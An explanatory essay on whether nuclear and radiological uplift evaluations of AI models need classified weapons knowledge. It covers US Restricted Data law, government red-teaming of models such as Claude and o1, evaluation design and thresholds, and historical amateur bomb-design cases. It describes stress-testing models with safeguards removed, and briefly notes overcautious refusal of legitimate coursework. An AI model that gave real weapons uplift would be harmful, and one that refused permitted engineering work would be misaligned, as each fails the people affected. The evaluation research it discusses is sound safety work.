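# Whether nuclear and radiological risk assessments of AI models need classified weapons knowledge

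## What a nuclear uplift assessment asks and what US law keeps secret

Companies that build large AI models, and some governments, test whether those models would help someone make a nuclear or radiological weapon. Specialists give a model questions or tasks and mark its output against a reference answer, which they treat as correct. Markers who are unsure of an answer can look it up in most subjects, but often not in nuclear weapon design, because US law has kept much of that subject secret since 1946. Without government authorisation, they may not read the documents that would settle the question.

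OpenAI faced this problem when it tested o1, a model it released in December 2024. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer and nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the test questions, which covered topics including improvised nuclear devices. OpenAI's safety report said that its testers had used no classified information and no Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons secrets), and that this limited its ability to assess certain steps in weapons development. OpenAI still believed that o1 could not meaningfully help anyone develop such a weapon, as far as it could test.

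If a model like o1 writes a fluent answer to a weapon design problem, a nuclear engineer can check the physics against textbooks and the arithmetic by hand. But the evidence for whether a device built that way would work may be in design records and test results that the engineer is not authorized to see. Without those records, the engineer may be unable to tell a correct answer from a fluent wrong one.

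### Uplift, accuracy and danger

What these tests are ultimately after is uplift: the extra chance of success, or the saving of time and skill, that a model gives someone compared with the means they would have without it. For the chance of success, one can write it as a difference:

$$U = P(\text{success} \mid \text{other means and the model}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{other means alone})$$

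Uplift depends on who is using the model. An undergraduate with a search engine and a state weapons programme have very different alternatives to it, so no single uplift figure applies to everyone. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, recruited people with little or no training in the relevant science. Some planned a simulated attack with the model, and others used ordinary internet search.

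In the formula, U also depends heavily on the other obstacles. Suppose a group has one chance in 1,000 of getting enough weapons-usable material (plutonium or enriched uranium of a kind and amount that could make a nuclear explosive) and, with it, one chance in five of building a device that works. Its overall chance is 0.0002. A model that doubles the group's chance of building a working device doubles the overall chance to 0.0004, but U is only 0.0002. For a group that already holds the material, the same help gives a U of 0.2, a thousand times as much. Both cases are a doubling, so an assessor who reports only that a model "doubles the chance" leaves out most of what a reader needs.

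People who discuss nuclear testing often run three questions together:

- Is the output accurate?
- Is it dangerous, in the sense that it would carry someone past a step that matters?
- Does it add to what the user could already find?

A correct explanation of why uranium nuclei split is harmless. Even a correct answer about something that does matter for weapons may provide no uplift if the same information has been in public libraries for decades. An inaccurate answer can have negative uplift if someone trusts it and loses months as a result.

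Gupta and colleagues kept these judgements separate. Their experts scored each step of each plan for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success, without knowing whether the planner had used the model. They called uplift material only if a score rose by a statistically significant amount and by at least a tenth of the scale, both for plans written from scratch with the model and for older plans revised with it. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 26% of nuclear cases and 69% of chemical ones, but neither domain showed material uplift. Only the radiological domain did, in a pre-release version to which Amazon later added safeguards. Output that sounds expert, or even is expert-level, is therefore weak evidence of uplift on its own.

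### The kinds of threat

The phrase "nuclear and radiological" covers threats that have little in common technically. A nuclear explosive releases energy through fission or fusion and requires weapons-usable material. A radiological device spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and the material may come from medical or industrial equipment. Other threats include theft and smuggling of these materials and sabotage of a reactor or another site that holds radioactive material.

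OpenAI's questions for o1 touched on all of these. The nuclear part of the Amazon study was much narrower. Participants played a black-market smuggler with $75,000 who had to acquire nuclear material and transport it across a border. They didn't have to design anything, so the study's finding of no material nuclear uplift doesn't apply to weapon design.

Secrecy law treats the threats unequally too. The legal definition of Restricted Data centres on weapon design and the production of weapons material, and it seems to exclude a device that scatters a medical isotope. Plans for guarding civilian nuclear sites and shipments come under a separate regime. Quist's *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* explains that in 1980 Congress gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission power over "Safeguards Information", which is unclassified but cannot be freely disclosed.

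### Restricted Data

The secrecy comes from the Atomic Energy Act, which Congress passed in 1946 and replaced in 1954. An early draft tried to leave basic science free and restrict only the related technical information. According to Quist, the two proved hard to separate, and Congress put nearly all atomic-energy information under control.

The definition now in force, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* entry reproduces, takes in all data concerning:

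- the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons
- the production of special nuclear material, which broadly means plutonium and enriched uranium
- the use of that material to produce energy.

The definition excludes only data that the government has declassified or moved to another category. It contains no test of harm and does not specify who must have produced the data.

The U.S. Code's *Policy of Commission* and the sections that follow it set out how information can be removed from the Restricted Data category. They still refer to "the Commission", the old Atomic Energy Commission, whose power to declassify now lies with the Department of Energy. The department must continuously review Restricted Data and declassify what it finds can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security". If the data relate mainly to the military use of weapons, the Department of Defense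 must agree that publication poses no "unreasonable risk", and the President decides if the two departments disagree. The 1946 test was stricter, allowing officials to release only what would not adversely affect the common defence at all. Quist reads the change of wording as a deliberate shift towards openness.

The Department of Energy and the Department of Defense can move data on the military use of weapons out of Restricted Data if they agree that ordinary defence safeguards are enough. The data then become Formerly Restricted Data, which is still classified despite its name. Aftergood (2012), in *Congress Will Allow Energy Dept to Reclassify Nuke Info*, explains that Formerly Restricted Data generally concerns the use of nuclear weapons and Restricted Data mostly their design, and that the public can in practice see neither. Military personnel can read Formerly Restricted Data with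 their ordinary military clearances. The Department of Energy can also move information about other countries' atomic programmes out of Restricted Data, while keeping it classified, if the Director of National Intelligence agrees. Since 2013 the department has been able to return weapon-design information and foreign-programme information to Restricted Data if the other agency concerned consents.

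Restricted Data is not declassified merely because someone leaks it or an outsider publishes a correct calculation of it. Legal secrecy is therefore a poor measure of uplift when testing a model. A model's answer can match Restricted Data and add nothing for a user who could have found the same information online in ten minutes. An answer can also save a beginner months of reading even if everything in it is unclassified.

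### "Born secret" and the dispute over it

Most US secrets become secret when an authorised official decides to classify them, but Restricted Data requires no such decision. On the reading known as "born secret" or "born classified", information that fits the definition is classified from the moment it exists, whoever produced it. Quist notes the odd consequence that a private person could produce Restricted Data and then lack the clearance to possess it. The Act forbids passing such information to people whom the government has not authorised to receive it, but it does not forbid working it out. How that rule applies to text that a model generates is a separate question.

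Ordinary classification, by contrast, rests on presidential orders. President Carter's 1978 order, quoted in the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), ruled out classifying private research that drew on no classified information, unless the government acquired a proprietary interest in it. Presidents also have less freedom with nuclear secrets. In *Can Trump Just Declare Nuclear Secrets Unclassified?* (2022), Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, thought it unlikely that a president could declassify Restricted Data by personal authority, regardless of whether a president could do so with other secrets.

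Government lawyers have defended the born-secret reading by pointing out that Congress in 1946 was making the production of fissionable material a government monopoly. Given that, they argued in a brief quoted in a New York Law Journal column, control over information from its birth "is not so surprising".

The text of the law supports this reading somewhat less than its name suggests. Quist observes that the Act never states that Restricted Data is "classified"; readers infer it from the provisions on declassification. The Department of Energy's 1998 regulations require the Secretary or Deputy Secretary to determine, personally and in writing, that privately generated information is Restricted Data. It is hard to see what this determination adds if the information had that status from the moment it was created. The Secretary first used the power in June 2001, for information about a laser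 process that separates isotopes.

Secrecy News (2021), Aftergood's newsletter, called the classification of private work "constitutionally questionable". *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) explains that American courts presume a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before publication, is unlawful and allow exceptions only in extremely narrow circumstances. Courts have had few chances to decide whether nuclear secrecy is one of those exceptions. Prosecutors hesitate to bring such cases because a trial may expose more of the secret, and when they do act on a leak of nuclear weapons data, they often charge espionage instead.

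Most private parties have complied. Quist records that *Scientific American* cut sentences from an article on the hydrogen bomb in 1950 and destroyed 3,000 printed copies, and that four companies gave up private research on uranium centrifuges in the 1960s after the Atomic Energy Commission asked them to stop. The government sued only one publisher, *The Progressive* magazine, in 1979, and then dropped the case. The constitutional question therefore remains open, and an AI company or a university would take a considerable legal risk by planning its testing on the assumption that the born-secret reading is wrong.

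### Clearance and need-to-know

A clearance is an official finding that the government can trust a person with classified information. For Restricted Data, the standard in the U.S. Code is that access "will not endanger the common defense and security". The Department of Energy has its own clearances. Q, the higher one, is for full access. Congress's 1954 revision of the law led to a lower one, L, for information at the Confidential level. In the debate about AI testing, a cleared expert is a specialist authorised to see classified weapons information.

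To see classified information, a person needs both a security clearance and a particular job that requires that information. The second requirement is called need-to-know, and the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, applied it very strictly. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that OpenAI had researchers with security clearance who would review uses of its models in nuclear security work. Before those researchers could look up a weapon design to mark a chatbot's answer, someone in government would have to decide that their work requires it. Even then, they could not explain the mark to an uncleared colleague if the explanation contained Restricted Data.

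### Who does the testing

The National Nuclear Security Administration, or NNSA, has the deepest knowledge of US weapons. It is a semi-autonomous part of the Department of Energy that maintains the nuclear stockpile (Exchange Monitor, *Morning Briefing*, 2025). Its three weapons laboratories are Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude models in April 2024, deliberately trying to draw harmful output from them. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment, and it did not disclose the findings.

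Both partners gave the same reason for the arrangement. An NNSA official told Axios that the agency was "uniquely situated" for such work, and Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* describes assessing nuclear risk as challenging for a private company acting alone. Each had some interest in presenting the partnership as necessary. OpenAI's caveat about o1 is somewhat better evidence, because OpenAI was admitting a weakness in its own test.

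The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Department of Commerce, has a wider brief. It is the government's main point of contact for companies on AI testing. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, and that developers frequently gave it versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. Its agreements allow tests in classified settings, with specialists from other agencies taking part through the TRAINS Taskforce. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* lists five developers under such agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI has no weapons laboratories of its own, so it depends on the Department of Energy for questions of weapon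 design.

Britain's counterpart is the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models for national security and other risks. The United Kingdom has its own nuclear weapons and weapons scientists, but US law permits exchanges of Restricted Data with another country only under specified kinds of agreement.

Developers can run their models without safeguards, see how customers use them and decide whether to release them, but they do not have the government's weapon-design records. In Anthropic's partnership with NNSA, neither side could share everything, because NNSA had to keep certain information classified and Anthropic had to protect its users' data.

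## Which steps of an assessment need classified knowledge

Anthropic went to NNSA because it did not think a private company could assess nuclear risk alone. Marina Favaro, Anthropic's lead on national security policy, told Axios that testing AI for some national security risks takes expertise that only the federal government has. Others in the industry take a similar view. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) states that a comprehensive evaluation would require collaboration with the Department of Energy. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, held workshops with nuclear security specialists in 2025. Its *Research Update* (2026) reports that experts warned at the outset that progress would be hard without deep nuclear expertise and highly classified information.

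A White House memorandum (2024) made this view government policy. President Biden put the Commerce Department in charge of unclassified testing for cyber, biological and chemical risks, but gave nuclear risk to the Department of Energy. He asked the department to build facilities for classified and unclassified tests, including tests that used Restricted Data and "relevant classified threat information". Restricted Data can show whether a model's answer about weapon design is right, while threat information concerns who might use the answer and how. NNSA leads this testing for the whole US government, according to the Department of Energy's *AI* page.

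None of these people set out their reasoning in full. In its strongest form, it goes roughly like this:

1. The records that show which weapon designs work are secret. They include test results, and calculations that designers have checked against those results.
2. Public accounts of weapon design mix true statements with false ones. Officials cannot correct the errors without giving away the truth.
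3. Someone who marks a model's answers from public sources alone will therefore sometimes be unable to tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one.
4. Nobody can settle the matter by experiment, because that would mean building the device and setting it off.
5. Whether a model gives uplift on weapon design depends on whether its answers are right at the steps that matter.
6. So an assessment of uplift on weapon design needs a marker who can see the secret records, which means a cleared expert.

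Classified records matter in these assessments largely because assessors cannot test weapon designs by experiment. A tester who doubts a model's computer code, by contrast, can run it without a clearance.

Government specialists can't set off a device to check it either, but they have the records and long practice in using them. In its 2026 budget request, the Department of Energy (2025) says that NNSA applies the expertise behind its stockpile programme to "assessing foreign weapons programs and potential terrorist devices". That task is very close to the AI assessor's, which is to judge whether a device designed by someone else, probably with less knowledge, would work. Although a budget request isn't a neutral document, this is better support for the argument than either partner's praise of the partnership.

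The conclusion covers only weapon design, and mainly the marking of answers. An assessment involves a good deal more than marking.

### Going through an assessment in order

| Step | What secret knowledge adds | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a threat scenario | Intelligence on who is trying and by what route; the weak points of real sites | The test may cover a route that no attacker would take |
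| Write the questions | Knowledge of which problems actually stop builders; reference answers to them | Questions drift towards what textbooks cover |
| Draw out the model's best performance | Better follow-up questions on design | Testers may drop a useful line of questioning or pursue a dead end |
| Score accuracy | Design records and test results | Some design answers go unmarked, and some get the wrong mark |
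| Compare with a user who has no model | Little, except in marking what each user produces | The gaps in scoring carry over |
| Set a threshold | A sense of how close real groups are, and what help would be enough | The threshold is a round number with no known link to danger |
| Decide | The reasons behind a warning | Decision-makers must take the warning on trust |

At the first step, assessors mostly lack threat information. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers who cannot see realistic details of threats and vulnerabilities struggle to map the pathways to harm, and then to design tests and set meaningful thresholds. It proposes focusing on the two outcomes that specialists at its workshops ranked as most severe: theft of material that could go into a nuclear device, and sabotage of a nuclear facility. Both either come before weapon design or don't involve it, so the Forum argues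 that assessors who focus on them can "effectively" avoid the problem of classified weapons knowledge.

Testing whether a model can help plan a theft only partly avoids the need for classified knowledge, because much of the critical information about facility security is itself sensitive or classified, as the same paper notes. This problem is probably easier to work around than the secrecy of weapon design. A tester can invent a facility, including its guards and fences, and ask a model to plan a theft, and specialists can mark the plan using general security principles. The same approach doesn't work for weapon design, because a tester would learn nothing from an answer based on invented physical laws. But a test of theft planning doesn't address the concern that a model would help with design.

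Question-writers without clearance can cover the published science thoroughly, but they are less likely to know where past designers got stuck, since some of that history is secret. They may therefore write many questions about problems that never stopped anyone. Cleared writers may be unable to publish their best questions, because a list of the questions that matter is itself informative. They can sometimes share a less sensitive version. NNSA, for example, needed secret knowledge to compile its list of risk indicators, but wrote the list at a classification level that let Anthropic's staff read it and use it without that knowledge.

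Getting a model's best performance mostly takes AI skill. Testers switch off the safeguards, give the model tools, try many prompts and perhaps fine-tune it (train it further on extra material). The White House memorandum asked for tests of models both with and without such changes. Classified knowledge can distort this step. If a weapons laboratory fine-tuned a model on Restricted Data and then found it dangerous, the finding would apply to a model that no ordinary attacker could have made. Experts who know the right answer can also steer a model towards it with follow-up questions, so the result reflects the expert's knowledge as well as the model's ability.

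Testers also need a model on a system approved for Restricted Data before they can put such data in a prompt, and these systems have been scarce. FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission* reports that NNSA has authorised its first cloud environment for processing secret and restricted data.

The argument for clearance is strongest for scoring. It is much weaker than one might expect for the comparison with an unaided user. That user has only public sources, so an assessor can find out what those sources offer by giving people a search engine and a time limit.

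Comparing the model's answers with what a search finds can make up for some of the gaps in scoring. If the model makes a claim that the search also turned up, it has added nothing to the user's chance of success on that point apart from saving time, whether the claim is true or false. An uncleared assessor can confirm the match. Classified knowledge matters when the model's answer differs from what the search found, or when the search finds several incompatible answers and the model picks one. A model that reliably picked the right one would help a builder considerably without making any new claim, and an uncleared assessor might not notice.

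A threshold depends on both a value judgement and a fact. The value judgement is how much risk to tolerate, which companies, governments and the public can decide without security clearances. The fact is how much a given score adds to the risk, and some of the evidence for that is classified. Gupta and colleagues at Amazon required a gain of a tenth of the scale before they called uplift material, and they didn't need classified information to choose that threshold. But no public evidence shows that a real group's prospects change at that point.

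The final decision also depends on the drawbacks of caution, which are not secret. Anthropic points out that an overcautious system might refuse to help with legitimate coursework in nuclear engineering. A company can assess that drawback by itself, but to weigh it against a government warning, it needs some idea of how serious the warning is, and the government may be unable to share the details.

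### An invented example with 100 answers

How much does it matter if some answers go unmarked? The numbers below are invented and describe no real model.

A model answers 100 questions on weapon design. A marker without clearance can settle 60 of the answers from open sources and finds that 30 are correct and 30 are wrong. The marker cannot settle the other 40. If all 40 are wrong, the model's true accuracy is 30%. If all 40 are correct, it is 70%. In general, with $N$ answers, of which the marker settles $S$ and finds $C$ correct, the true accuracy $A$ satisfies

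$$\frac{C}{N} \;\le\; A \;\le\; \frac{C + (N - S)}{N}$$

The gap between the two ends is simply the share of answers that the marker could not settle, here 40 percentage points.

Whether this gap matters depends on the threshold. Suppose the developer has promised extra safeguards for any model that scores 80% or more. This model cannot reach 80% even if every unsettled answer is correct, so the marker can report that it falls short. If the threshold is 25%, the model has already passed it, regardless of the 40 unsettled answers. The marker needs no classified knowledge in either case. If the threshold is 50%, the model reaches it only if at least 20 of the 40 unsettled answers are correct, and the marker cannot tell whether they are.

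Dropping the 40 answers and reporting 30 out of 60, or 50%, would assume that the model does equally well on the questions that open sources can settle and on those they can't. This is doubtful, because open sources settle the questions that people have written most about, and a model has presumably learned most about those too.

More library work narrows the range but may not show whether accuracy is above the 50% threshold. If the marker settles another 20 answers and finds 10 correct, the range shrinks to between 40% and 60%, which still includes the threshold. Mistakes by the marker widen the range. Suppose that public sources have misled the marker on up to five of the original 60 answers, in either direction. Without the extra 20 answers, the true accuracy could then be anywhere from 25% to 75%. The bottom of that range is exactly 25%, so the verdict on the 25% threshold no longer has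 any margin.

For the 50% threshold, a cleared expert needs to see only the 40 unsettled answers and can stop after finding 20 correct or 21 wrong. So even an assessment that needs classified knowledge may take only a few days of a cleared expert's time.

The developer could also count every unsettled answer as correct instead of consulting the expert. The model would then score 70%, pass the 50% threshold and get the extra safeguards. This policy is reasonable when the safeguards impose little burden, but a model that got all 40 unsettled answers wrong would get the same safeguards as one that got them all right.

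### Why the average can mislead

The 100 questions in the example are almost certainly not equally important, although it has treated them that way so far. The answers that open sources can settle will tend to concern well-known science, while the rest are more likely to concern the choices that decide whether a device works, because the government has tried hardest to keep those secret.

Suppose that all 40 unsettled answers concern such decisive steps. A model that gets all 40 right, along with 30 of the others, scores 70%. This is below the 80% threshold, so the developer adds no safeguards, even though the model got every decisive step right. If the model instead gets all 40 wrong, it scores 30% and passes the 25% threshold on background science alone, so the developer restricts a model that would have misled a builder. The uncleared marker applied the rules correctly in both cases, but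 both verdicts were poor guides to how dangerous the model was.

Averages also hide how errors combine. Imagine a task with five steps, all of which have to go right. A model that is right 80% of the time at each step, independently, gets through all five with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. A model that is always right on four steps and always wrong on the fifth also averages 80%, but its chance of getting through is zero. (This treats every error as fatal. A real builder might notice one and fix it.)

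An assessor can reduce the problem by reporting a separate score for each step, along with the number of answers at that step that could not be graded. Those answers remain ungraded, but readers can see whether they concern background material or the decisive steps. The assessor still needs some knowledge of which steps are decisive, and an assessor without a clearance may know this only in outline.

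### How well the premises hold up

Public knowledge seems to be enough to identify some errors in a model's weapon designs, so assessors don't always need classified records. According to the blog post *AI Nuclear Weapons* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025), the historian Alex Wellerstein asked ChatGPT and Google's Gemini to design nuclear weapons and judged the results garbled, although some attempts were better than others.

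However, rejecting a design is easier than confirming one. An assessor can reject a design by using public sources to find one serious error, but can confirm it only by knowing that every important part is right. Assessors without clearance can therefore reject many designs from weak models, which make glaring mistakes. As models improve, these mistakes disappear first and a larger share of the rest can be found only by checking secret records, so this argument for cleared assessors gets stronger over time. Wellerstein's test took place in or before 2025, and models have improved a great deal since then.

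Another objection is that accuracy is not the same as uplift, so marking is the wrong thing for assessors to worry about. For example, in OpenAI's biology tests of o1, specialists compared answers from the model, without its safeguards, with answers from human experts. They preferred o1's answers 75% of the time for accuracy, 69% for ease of understanding and 80% for ease of carrying out in a laboratory. OpenAI still concluded that its models did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because that takes hands-on skills that a model cannot replace.

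Defenders of cleared assessment can accept that accuracy is not sufficient for uplift and still argue that assessors need to check it, because a model that is wrong at the decisive steps will not usually raise anyone's chance of success. The biologists could establish that o1's answers were good before asking whether good answers were enough. An assessor of weapon design who lacks a clearance may be unable to tell whether a model's answers are accurate.

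The objection is stronger when some other obstacle limits what accurate answers can achieve. The Frontier Model Forum regards access to high-quality nuclear material as the main bottleneck for a malicious actor, ahead of knowledge. The imaginary group from earlier has one chance in 1,000 of getting material and an overall chance of success of 0.0002. Even a model that made the design certain to work could raise the overall chance only to 0.001, so an assessor can calculate, without marking any of the model's answers, that the uplift from design help is at most 0.0008.

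Many people would say that 0.0008 is too large to ignore when the risk is a nuclear explosion. The estimate for getting material also depends on evidence about thefts and guarding, and the best of that evidence may be secret too. For a state, or a group that already has the material, the difficulty of getting it places little limit on the risk. That difficulty is a good reason to worry less about amateurs with chatbots, but it does not make design knowledge irrelevant for everyone.

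Cleared specialists may misjudge how useful an answer is to a novice because they are not novices themselves. Someone who has worked on weapons for twenty years may read a sketchy answer, fill in the gaps without noticing and call it dangerous, although a beginner could do nothing with it. The specialist may also dismiss an explanation as elementary when it would save a beginner three months. Clearance gives specialists access to the right answers, but it does not help them predict what a confused person will do with those answers.

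NNSA's specialists assess potential terrorist devices, so they have practice in thinking about crude efforts by people with limited means, but judging a device is different from predicting how its builder learns. It would be better to have novices write plans with and without the model, and have cleared experts grade them without knowing which plans had the model's help, much as the experts in the Amazon study did. For weapon design, a novice who wrote a good plan would, on the born-secret reading of the law, have created Restricted Data and have no right to keep it, so the study would probably have to take place under government control from the start.

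Wrong answers can delay a builder, but an assessor can't count on that delay without first establishing that an answer is wrong, which may require classified records for design questions. The delay also depends on the builder not noticing the error, and a builder who gets different answers from two models has reason to suspect one. The assessor can't safely publish a list of the errors, since that would help builders avoid them.

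### What Sandia staff say about commercial models

Staff at the weapons laboratories can question commercial models and check the answers against classified records, so their opinion of the answers is useful, but very little of it is public. The clearest public remark comes from Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who leads a project to train one AI model across the three NNSA laboratories. In Sandia Lab News' *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, he said that commercial language models "often fall short" on queries relevant to NNSA's mission because they lack access to the laboratories' specialised data.

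The project is meant to fix this. Each laboratory trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the weights, the numbers that hold what the model has learned, so the data never leave the laboratory. Software averages the three sets of weights and sends the result back for another round of training. By December 2025 the team had a prototype named Chandler.

Rajamanickam's remark supports the first premise of the argument for clearance. Someone in a position to know says that the laboratories hold relevant information that commercial models lack, and that the models' answers show this gap. The remark is much weaker evidence that commercial models are bad at weapon design in the sense that matters for uplift.

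"Mission-relevant" covers many kinds of knowledge. Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* page describes the model as tailored for "ND applications", presumably nuclear deterrence, and gives the goal of shortening modernisation cycles that last more than a decade. An engineer who maintains an existing US warhead might ask about its manufacturing history or how a particular part has aged. A model could fail every such question for lack of the records, and the remark doesn't show whether that model could still give useful general help to someone attempting a first, crude device.

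No published scores support Rajamanickam's claim either. *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (Carlson, 2026) gives the same motive, that the department's proprietary data are not on the internet. It reports training times, processing speeds and memory problems, but no results on weapon-design questions. The team built on small or medium-sized open models, mainly Meta's Llama 3 family, whose training data stop in December 2023. The team also used public scientific papers to compare shared training with ordinary training. The work is therefore weak evidence of how the strongest commercial models of 2026 would do. Rajamanickam also had a reason to stress what commercial models lack, because he was explaining why his project is needed.

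The National Nuclear Security Administration announced in *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* (2025) that Los Alamos was running OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer on a classified network, to speed up national security research. A model that lacks the laboratories' records can still reason well about information that its users supply. This helps a cleared scientist, who can supply the records, more than an outsider who can't. Success at Los Alamos therefore would not demonstrate uplift for a terrorist group, and the Sandia remark does not rule it out.

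Heidy Khlaaf is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. The institute's *Anthropic Has a Plan* summarises her view that a language model is only as good as its training data, and that Anthropic's nuclear classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. This conclusion seems too strong. A model trained only on public material could still save a beginner time or choose correctly between conflicting public claims. Whether any current model can choose correctly between claims about weapon design would have to be tested, and an assessor would need the secret records to recognise the correct choices.

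## What past designs by people without clearance show

People were trying to design nuclear weapons from public sources decades before language models existed. Three American cases from the 1960s and 1970s are documented well enough to be useful here: an experiment at a weapons laboratory, a student's term paper, and a magazine article that the government went to court to stop. All three raise the questions of whether someone without secret knowledge can produce a sound design and whether such a person can tell that a design is sound. The second question is closer to what someone marking a model's answers has to do.

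### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964, US officials worried about the "Nth country problem", the prospect that an unknown number of further countries would get the bomb. The Lawrence Radiation Laboratory at Livermore, California, one of two laboratories that designed US nuclear weapons, decided to find out how far a few capable physicists could get in designing a bomb without secret information. W. J. Frank, the weapons designer who coordinated the work, edited *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment* (Frank, 1967). The Department of Energy released parts of it in 1995, according to *1960s "Nth Country Experiment" Foreshadows Today's Concerns* (Burr, 2003).

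The laboratory chose David Dobson and David Pipkorn, who had just finished their doctorates and worked on the experiment half-time. Robert Selden, also a new PhD, joined them full-time in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had worked on weapons. Dobson had never taken a course in nuclear physics, and Selden had taken a one-semester course.

The physicists were still far from typical. When someone later asked whether any three physicists could have done the same, Frank suggested they could not. He placed these three in the top quartile of American physics PhDs, according to the National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that obtains and publishes declassified records.

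The three could read anything unclassified. They could also request calculations and experiments, and laboratory staff would supply the results as if they were the imaginary country's own research groups. Requests and answers had to be in writing, because Frank worried that staff might give something away with a raised eyebrow. Staff were also supposed to answer only what the three had asked. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) compared them to a New Englander who is asked whether a road goes to Boston and says yes without mentioning that the tourist is driving the wrong way.

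The three designers did hold Q clearances. On the born-secret reading of the law, anything they designed would be classified as soon as it existed, so they needed clearances to work on their own design. They had to avoid all other classified information and kept a list of possible leaks, which included a paperweight on a colleague's desk. Selden once left when a colleague began describing a weapons problem in the office next door.

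Dobson noted that the remarks on the list counted as leaks only because the speakers knew the truth about weapon design. Similarly, when an expert marks a model's answer correct, the reader learns much more if that expert has seen the records.

The laboratory had expected the experiment to take a year. The designers submitted their final report in December 1966, after about three person-years of work over two and a half years. They estimated that writing the report took about half a person-year, but according to the 1969 account, documentation took almost half of the total effort.

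This work produced a design on paper. Under the rules, the designers were to assume that any material could be made in any shape, so they never had to obtain or machine anything. The laboratory estimated that a plant to produce the plutonium would cost about $60 million, plus $10 million a year to run.

### How cleared staff judged the design

The designers believed their weapon was credible without a test. Two Livermore physicists, F. S. Eby and L. S. Germain, checked it using computer programs the designers did not have. Government reviewers have blacked out most of their critique, but a few sentences remain. Eby and Germain calculated different values for two of the designers' numbers and thought confidence in the expected yield (the energy the explosion would release) was "unwarranted".

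Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, concluded that the public had neither evidence that the design was a success nor proof that it was a flop. The closest thing to a verdict came decades later, when Dobson told a newspaper that Frank had said to the designers that their device would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein thought this meant fairly little without knowing what units Frank had in mind. He suspected that the yield would have been modest, but called this a hunch.

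The public record has improved since then. In 2025, the National Security Archive published the 1969 account with most of its contents removed. The published version includes Frank's introduction to a briefing that he and the designers gave around the government. He told audiences that two facts were unclassified: the designers had used only unclassified sources, and the experiment had succeeded. The design was described as "workable" in a State Department notice for one of these briefings.

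This is better evidence than a remark remembered after decades, because Frank was a veteran weapons designer who had access to the laboratory's evaluation. But he had also run the experiment, and the official who wrote the notice had learned about the design from an earlier briefing. Neither defined success. The designers had been asked for a "militarily significant" yield but given no figure. A design could meet that standard and still fall well short of its predicted yield, so Frank and the two critics may all have been right.

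Much is still secret, including the test results that the laboratory gave the designers, the conclusions about whether the design was practicable, and the list of what they had read. The 1969 account contains nearly a hundred questions about the experiment, most of them blacked out. One legible question is whether the designers found any document particularly misleading. Reviewers have withheld the answer, which would be useful because the argument for cleared markers relies partly on the claim that errors in public sources mislead careful readers.

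The designers' own full report is also still unavailable. Correspondence on MuckRock, a site that publishes records requests, shows that NNSA found the report after someone requested it, but said the declassification review would not be finished "for quite a long time".

The designers' account of their own progress may be more useful than the missing verdict. They had a complete design by the end of 1965, then continued with calculations they expected to take a month or two. The calculations took much longer and led to what they called a completely new level of understanding, which they had not expected. They admitted that if they had known how long the work would take, they would have submitted a design based on their earlier understanding. After a year and a half on the problem, three strong physicists still did not know how much they were missing.

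### John Aristotle Phillips's term paper

In 1976, John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, wrote a paper on how to design an atomic bomb. He wanted the government to guard plutonium better, and argued that if an average or below-average physics student could design a workable bomb on paper, "almost any intelligent person could" (quoted in Zhang and Henderson, *AI "Born Secret"?*).

Phillips wrote the paper for a seminar on arms control taught by Harold Feiveson and the physicist Freeman Dyson. Dyson agreed to advise him on the condition that he would tell Phillips only what was already in physics libraries, because security rules forbade him to say more. The condition was meant to keep secrets out of the paper, but it also prevented Dyson from correcting a mistake if doing so would reveal a secret. An adviser who discusses a student's work in person may also give something away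 by his reactions, which is why Livermore had insisted on written questions.

Phillips got an A, and the press called him the "A-Bomb Kid". Lange writes in *Rally 'Round the Cannon*, an article in Princeton's alumni magazine, that Phillips guessed at one part of the device and found everything else important in public sources. Students argued for months about whether the design would have worked.

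None of the public reactions to Phillips's paper establish whether his bomb would have worked. The grade was for a term paper in a disarmament seminar, and Dyson could admire what Phillips had found in libraries without vouching for the design. Time reports that the government classified the paper, but information can be Restricted Data without being accurate. A flawed design might contain some correct parts that officials want to keep secret.

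Foreign interest is no better as evidence. Lange says French and Pakistani callers asked for a copy of the paper, while according to Time, Pakistani agents tried to kidnap Phillips. Either account shows at most that someone thought the paper might be useful.

Wellerstein says critics of Phillips's paper, and of another 1970s design by Dimitri Rotow, raised a general objection that he also raises about the Livermore design. Without test data, a designer has little basis for confidence that a weapon will work as planned. This objection undermines Phillips's confidence but doesn't show that his design would have failed. Official silence would be expected whether or not the design worked, because a cleared expert who knew the answer could not have announced it without confirming or correcting public claims about weapons.

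Even if the design was sound, it doesn't show that "almost any intelligent person" could produce one. Phillips was a physics student at Princeton, and one such student's success is little evidence of how often other people would succeed.

### United States v. Progressive

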